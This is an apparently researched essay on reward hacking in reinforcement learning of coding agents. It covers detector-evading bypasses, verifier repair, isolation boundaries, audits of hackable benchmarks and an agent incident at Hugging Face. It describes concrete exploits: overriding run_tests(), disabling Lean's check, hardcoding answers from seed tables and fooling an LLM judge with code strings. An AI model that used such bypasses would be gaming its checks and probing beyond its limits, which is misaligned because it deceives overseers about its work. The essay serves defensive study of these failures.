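In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data. If the filter drops obvious bypasses but misses a disguised one, the update reinforces the disguised one, and the next batch comes from a policy slightly more likely to produce it. Suppose a missed bypass starts in 0.1% of episodes and becomes 5% more common with each update. After 100 updates, it would appear in about 13% of episodes. The detector's recall would fall, even though the detector hadn't changed, because a larger share of the bypasses would be the kind it misses.

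Ward and colleagues rely on this difference in their method. During supervised fine-tuning, they allow a few unlabelled hacks in some of the updates because the data are fixed. They are more careful in reinforcement learning, where a hack that training reinforces could become more common later.

How strongly repeated selection favours a missed bypass depends on how many problems the bypass works on. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this with a tiny model that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The study varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of accepted errors fixed.

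At the start, about 13% of the accepted answers to an average problem were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and about half finished below the starting level. At a higher learning rate, all ten runs with the shared wrong answer ended well above the starting level. The effect of sharing a wrong answer across problems disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

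The explanation is that training makes a wrong answer less likely on problems where it is rejected and, because the parameters are shared, also on problems where it is accepted. A wrong answer that is accepted on every problem isn't suppressed this way. For a detector, the equivalent is a disguise that works on every task, such as dummy tests that always raise the test count.

Filtering would also weaken the resistance to narrower disguises. If a disguise fools the detector on one task but not on others, a penalty makes the disguise less likely wherever the detector catches it. A filter drops those episodes, so the only disguised episodes left in the update are from the task where the disguise succeeded.

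The same selection can occur without reinforcement learning. If developers repeatedly collect a model's own passing solutions, filter them with the same detector and fine-tune the model on what remains, each round starts from a model already trained on the bypasses the detector missed in the previous round. Developers could audit a random sample of the solutions that pass the filter to see whether missed bypasses are accumulating.

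## What can a detector do if it stays out of the reward?

If a detector's flags never change an episode's score, training does not directly reward the model for evading the detector. Developers can still use the flags to find and repair faults in the environment, and to check whether training is going wrong.

### From a flag to a repair

In the puzzle environment, a repair might begin with a telemetry rule that flags a passing episode in which none of the original tests ran. Developers replay the solution against those tests and find that its median function is wrong. An engineer then finds that the solution passed because the training program calls the policy's `run_tests()` instead of its own. The engineer fixes this by running the original tests in a separate process that never loads the policy's version. Before the environment goes back into use, the engineer checks that the saved bypass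 now fails and that a known correct solution still passes.

False alarms do less harm in the repair loop than in a penalty. In the earlier example of 10,000 episodes, a penalty would lower the reward of about 350 honest ones, whereas the repair loop takes some computing time for replays and some of an engineer's time.

Low recall is also less of a problem, because one caught bypass can expose the fault behind many others. If 50 episodes exploit the same fault and the detector has a 10% chance of catching each, it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one. This assumes the misses are random. A rule that never catches hardcoded solutions won't reveal the weak tests that let them through, no matter how many episodes exploit those tests.

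Large training runs need some automated diagnosis. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run of more than 100 million episodes in which judges examine groups of attempts to find faulty tasks. The company also gives zero reward to episodes that a judge classifies as hacks, so it doesn't keep all detection out of the reward.

### The sixteen attempts after a repair

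Suppose the repair makes all eleven bypasses in the earlier group fail. Only the three honest passes still earn the reward, so the pass rate is 3/16. Each pass has an advantage of √(13/3), or +2.08, and each failure has one of −√(3/13), or −0.48.

| Kind of attempt | Number | Flagged pass scores 0 | Repair that stops every bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bypass | 10 | −0.58 | −0.48 |
| Disguised bypass | 1 | +1.73 | −0.48 |
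| Honest pass | 3 | +1.73 | +2.08 |
| Honest failure | 2 | −0.58 | −0.48 |
| Sum for attempts that define `run_tests()` | 11 | −4.04 | −5.28 |

After the repair, training discourages the disguised bypass, even though no detector flagged it. On the harder puzzle that no honest attempt solved, the penalty gave the disguised bypass an advantage of +3.87. After the repair, all sixteen attempts would fail and the policy would learn nothing from the puzzle, which is a much better outcome.

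These benefits depend on a complete repair. If the engineer only rejects answers with an empty `run_tests()`, the ten plain bypasses fail, but the disguised one still passes because the verifier now has the same blind spot as the detector. The advantages are then the same as in the penalty column.

### How many environments need repair?

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often coding tasks accept wrong solutions. Most of the audit used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. Each task comes with the project's own fix, called the gold patch.

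Claude Sonnet 4 acted as the attacker on 49 tasks. It received the problem report, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and proposed up to three patches that would pass without solving the problem. Rajan ran the promising ones against each task's tests and compared the passing patches to the gold patch. Some matched it except for trivial differences. For each of the rest, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs to check whether the patch behaved differently from the gold patch.

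Fourteen of the 49 tasks accepted at least one of the attacker's patches, but three of those accepted only the correct fix. The other 11, or 22.4% of all tasks, accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct fix. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, didn't check for this difference and reported 28.6%. One accepted patch returned the literal text `memoryview`, which happened to satisfy the test.

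The rate depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong. It averaged 57.8% over three runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, and was 32.0% without the excerpt from the gold patch, which a policy in training wouldn't have. Because a patch can differ from the gold patch and still be a valid fix, a narrower count includes only differences on inputs that the problem report describes. By that count, the rates were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt. The tasks came from only two projects, so none of these figures is a good estimate for training environments in general.

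An attack shows what a task permits, which can be far more than models usually do. Rajan therefore also examined solutions that had passed their tests and that developers had used to fine-tune an open coding model. Of 873 that differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different answer on a case described in the problem report. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of them checked for the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a stored table.

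### Checking the repair

Rajan then had a language model write new tests to block the attacks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct patch because of ordinary programming errors, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. Adding such a test to a training environment would take the reward away from correct solutions.

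Other tests passed on both the correct patch and the attack, so they did not block the attack. A judge often missed these faults. In the run where it reported that seven of eight vulnerable tasks had been repaired, executing the tests confirmed only one repair. Discarding every test that failed on the correct patch helped, but the judge was still wrong in 16 of the 42 cases that execution could decide.

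Repair by language model worked much better once tests were kept or discarded based on the results of running them. In a later and larger audit of the same model's training data, Rajan confirmed 324 wrong fixes, and for 290 of them produced a test that passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong one. The evidence that all 324 fixes are wrong is weaker, because models judged them and no person reviewed the judgments.

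The checking code also needs to be tested. One of Rajan's scripts applied only the parts of a patch that fitted, then ran the tests without raising an error, so the results looked valid even when part of the patch was missing.

### A boundary instead of a patch

Zheng and colleagues argue that developers should repair the boundary between the agent's work and the verifier instead of blocking one exploit at a time. In their main example, a task in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the agent submitted a file with an option that turned off Lean's final check, followed by an invalid proof. The verifier already ran in isolation and rebuilt the whole project from scratch, but it loaded the option along with the proof and gave full reward.

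Rejecting files that contain this option would stop this exploit, but would leave open which other settings an agent may submit, which files the verifier may read and where the score must come from. A boundary settles these questions for every task. The agent can hand over only declared files of an agreed kind, the verifier takes its settings from elsewhere, and the training program accepts a score only from the verifier.

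To estimate how much such boundaries would help, Zheng and colleagues calculated which of 419 exploit episodes from 178 tasks each kind of isolation would have made impossible. Running the verifier in a separate environment was by far the most effective. It would have closed the exploited routes in 82 to 95% of the tasks affected by each of four weaknesses: access to hidden information, control of the verifier's files, undeclared files reaching the verifier, and scores from an untrusted source. Making task files read-only would have removed about a third of the routes that relied on changing the verifier's files. Blocking network access would have removed only about 2% of routes. These estimates cover past episodes, and an agent that finds one route closed may look for another.

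Two weaknesses remained under every kind of isolation. One is treating a crash or a skipped check as a pass, as the release gate in *Silent Success* did. The other is using a test that doesn't measure what the task intends, which is why isolation doesn't stop hardcoded answers.

Developers can also separate building a task from writing its reward. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to create 32,112 training tasks for models that operate a computer. One agent built the starting and finished states of each task. Another wrote the reward function without access to the first agent's scripts, because an agent that does both jobs tends to write a reward that re-checks its own construction steps. Models then voted on each task's quality, including its risk of reward hacking, and a trial run checked that the task was solvable. Training on a sample of these tasks raised a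 35-billion-parameter model's score from 54.5% to 62.1% on a separate benchmark. The rewards must have reflected a good deal of real work, though the score doesn't measure how many faults remained.

### Is repair too slow, and does it last?

Repairing faulty tasks takes time. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, another coding benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. A training run may produce thousands of bypasses in that time. Developers can withdraw a faulty task while they work on it, which is simpler than detecting every bypass. The policy can't learn from the task in the meantime, which is a serious drawback if most of the hard tasks are faulty.

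Engineers can also repair only the faults they know about. After those 404 hours, Sonnet 5.5 still found a way to pass 23 of 100 sampled tasks with wrong solutions. One of those tasks asked for a security option, and the accepted patch rejected only the two inputs used in the tests. Attacking the environment before training can uncover faults that no policy has exploited yet, and a boundary can block bypasses that nobody has thought of. Neither guarantees that the policy won't find another bypass during training.

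The repaired verifier is part of the reward, so training will exploit any weakness it still has. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a benchmark that tests assistants in a simulated smartphone. The benchmark's verifier checks each action that changes something against a reference action. It requires details such as message identifiers to match exactly and uses a language model to judge free text. When the researchers used this verifier as a reward, the agent learned to fill its answers to search tasks with increasingly complicated strings of code, which caused the judge to accept wrong answers.

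Froger and colleagues added a general check on the style of the text. They report that it stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking, but they give no rates for the runs before and after the change. The new check is also a judge that affects the reward, so its effect on training is hard to distinguish from that of a penalty. The fix to `run_tests()` is more secure because it removes the policy's control over which tests run.

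The researchers also tested the verifier. They altered reference actions in ways that should or shouldn't change its verdict and checked that it responded correctly. On 450 hand-labelled episodes, 99% of those the verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model judging alone. This is good evidence about how the verifier handles ordinary episodes, but training will push a policy toward unusual ones.

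### Measuring whether training is going wrong

Any verifier can have undiscovered faults, so developers also need a measurement that training doesn't optimize. A detector used in the reward can't provide one. As Jiang and colleagues point out, optimization changes the behaviour the detector has to recognize, so fewer flags may not mean fewer bypasses.

A detector that never affects the reward gives better evidence than one that does. It still isn't fully independent, since answers that evade one judge often evade others. The best choice is a different kind of check, such as replaying solutions against tests the policy has never seen. This may be too slow for every episode but practical for a random sample.

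Suppose that developers penalize flagged episodes and also replay 300 randomly chosen passing episodes at two points in training.

| Result in the sample of 300 | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes flagged by the detector in the reward | 120 | 6 |
| Episodes that fail the stronger check | 135 | 114 |

Flags have fallen by 95%, but failures have fallen by only about 16%. The detector caught at most 120 of 135 failures (89%) early in training and at most 6 of 114 (about 5%) late in training. The policy has moved to bypasses that the detector misses. Engineers can use the 108 or more unflagged failures to decide what to repair next.

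Some honest solutions also fail a stronger check, so developers need a baseline failure rate. Wong and colleagues could use a policy trained without the loophole. Developers who don't know the loophole can't train such a policy, but they can run the check on the untrained model or on solutions they have verified by hand.

Knowing when a bypass began is also useful, because developers can then return to an earlier version of the model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether detectors can find the onset in three runs, where hacking began at steps 91, 116 and 478. The detectors had to infer it from the training record, without access to the hidden bias that the researchers had added to the reward. Even with that information, the researchers could only narrow one of the onsets to between steps 115 and 161.

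Measurements are useful only if someone acts on them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that when OpenAI looked back at one of its training runs, it found that agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their normal tools failed, and that some had earned rewards for it. One had broken into the program it was supposed to recreate and copied the answer. Measuring this behavior during the run could have revealed the trend before training had reinforced it so often.

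### Discarding whole runs

If a detector kept out of the reward gives a bad result, developers can discard the model and train another in a different way. The blog post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this is much safer than training against the detector.

The post considers misaligned models in general, but its example also applies to models that bypass verifiers. Suppose 10% of training runs produce an honest model, and a detector passes 90% of honest models and 10% of dishonest ones. Out of 100 runs, nine honest models and nine dishonest ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being honest. If developers instead trained against a detector that is easy to evade, dishonest models would learn to pass, and a passing model's chance of being honest would probably stay near 10%.

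Discarding runs still selects against the detector. The nine dishonest models that remain are the one in ten that evaded it, so the same detector can't distinguish them from the honest ones. The selection is weak, since 18 of 100 runs pass and developers would need between five and six attempts on average to get one. A penalty selects more strongly because it applies the detector's verdict to every episode in a run, and each update builds on the previous ones. Discarding runs also selects more strongly if developers use the verdicts to decide what to try next. The post accepts that this can overfit to the detector, but argues that in ordinary machine learning this kind of overfitting is a much smaller problem than overfitting to the training data.

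A more serious difficulty is that the runs may all go wrong in the same way. In the puzzle environment, all ten runs without a countermeasure ended mostly in bypasses. If developers kept discarding flagged models and retraining, they would never get an honest one, only eventually a model whose bypasses escaped the detector. They have to change the environment or the training method between attempts, not just the random seed.

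A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that keeping a detector out of training isn't always better. By Bayes' rule,

odds of honesty after passing = odds before × P(pass if honest) / P(pass if dishonest).

In the example, multiplying prior odds of 1 to 9 by a ratio of 9 gives even odds. Training against the detector might let every model pass and reduce the ratio to 1, but it would still be the better choice if it raised the share of honest models above 50%. The penalties in the Countdown-Code experiments show that such an improvement is possible when a detector is nearly complete. The reply also recommends using discarded runs to learn which training methods work badly, instead of repeating runs until one passes.

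### Correcting the behaviour after the flag

Developers may not want to leave detected bypasses uncorrected just to preserve a measurement. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* includes an idea called "Add, don't replace". When the detector flags an action, the policy is asked to try again without misbehaving. Training rewards a good second attempt and leaves the first out of the update. A detector that flagged 5% of first attempts before should still flag about 5%, and users would receive the corrected version.

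Both attempts come from the same network, so learning to correct the second could also change the first. The post notes that developers would see this as a fall in the 5% rate. They could then put the correction in a separate set of added weights and switch it on only for second attempts. But they couldn't tell from the fall whether first attempts had become more honest or just harder to detect. The second attempt has the same problem as any penalized answer, because training rewards whatever the detector accepts. If the detector misses a bypass in the first attempt, there is no second attempt.

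The same list includes distillation, in which developers train a fresh model to imitate a reward-hacking one, using only episodes without hacks. Distillation needs far fewer episodes than reinforcement learning, so developers could use a slower and more reliable check on each one. According to the list, the new model might still pick up a tendency to hack, especially if both models started from the same base model.

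### Rewarding reports of faulty tasks

Developers can also give the policy an honest way to earn reward from a faulty task. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This would reduce the incentive to bypass the verifier, and engineers could use each accurate report to find what needs repair.

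The best evidence on reporting comes from models that were not trained to report. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight leading models nine programming problems with defective tests from *EVILGENIE*. Some runs included a tool for reporting a defect, some a written policy against reward hacking, and some both.

| What the model received | Runs with reward hacking |
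|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The share of correct solutions hardly changed, so the models weren't filing reports instead of trying to solve the tasks. Of 154 reports, 153 named the real defect. The reports also improved on ordinary monitoring. Where the tool was available, a judge that read the models' visible reasoning and code comments detected a defect in 38.2% of runs, and adding the reports raised this to 48.3%.

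The main limitation is that Gomez offered the tool only on defective problems, so the results can't show how often models would report a fault that doesn't exist. The instructions also described reporting as always preferable to gaming the tests, which may explain part of the effect. Reports earned no reward, so the models had little reason to invent them.

Training on accepted reports would give the policy a reason to file false ones. Suppose a pass earns 1, an accepted report earns 1.1, and the policy solves 5% of a set of hard but sound tasks. If the graders accept more than about 4.5% of false reports, reporting a fault earns more reward on average than attempting the task. The graders are then detectors whose decisions affect the reward, and the policy can learn which false reports they accept.

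Requiring the policy to demonstrate the exploits it reports would make false reports harder. It could submit two nearly identical wrong solutions, one with the exploit and one without, and running them would show whether only the first passes. Developers could also mix in tasks they know to be sound, to measure how often the policy reports faults that don't exist. The demonstration works for tests that accept wrong solutions but not for tests that reject correct ones, and many of Gomez's problems had tests that reject correct solutions. Requiring demonstrations also gives the policy practice at finding exploits, which it might later use without reporting them.

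The bonus alone also does little to discourage the bypass. If one of the two honest failures in the original sixteen attempts became an accepted report, that attempt's advantage would be +0.64, but each of the eleven bypasses would still have an advantage of +0.23. The bypasses would lose that advantage only when someone repaired or withdrew the task in response to the report.
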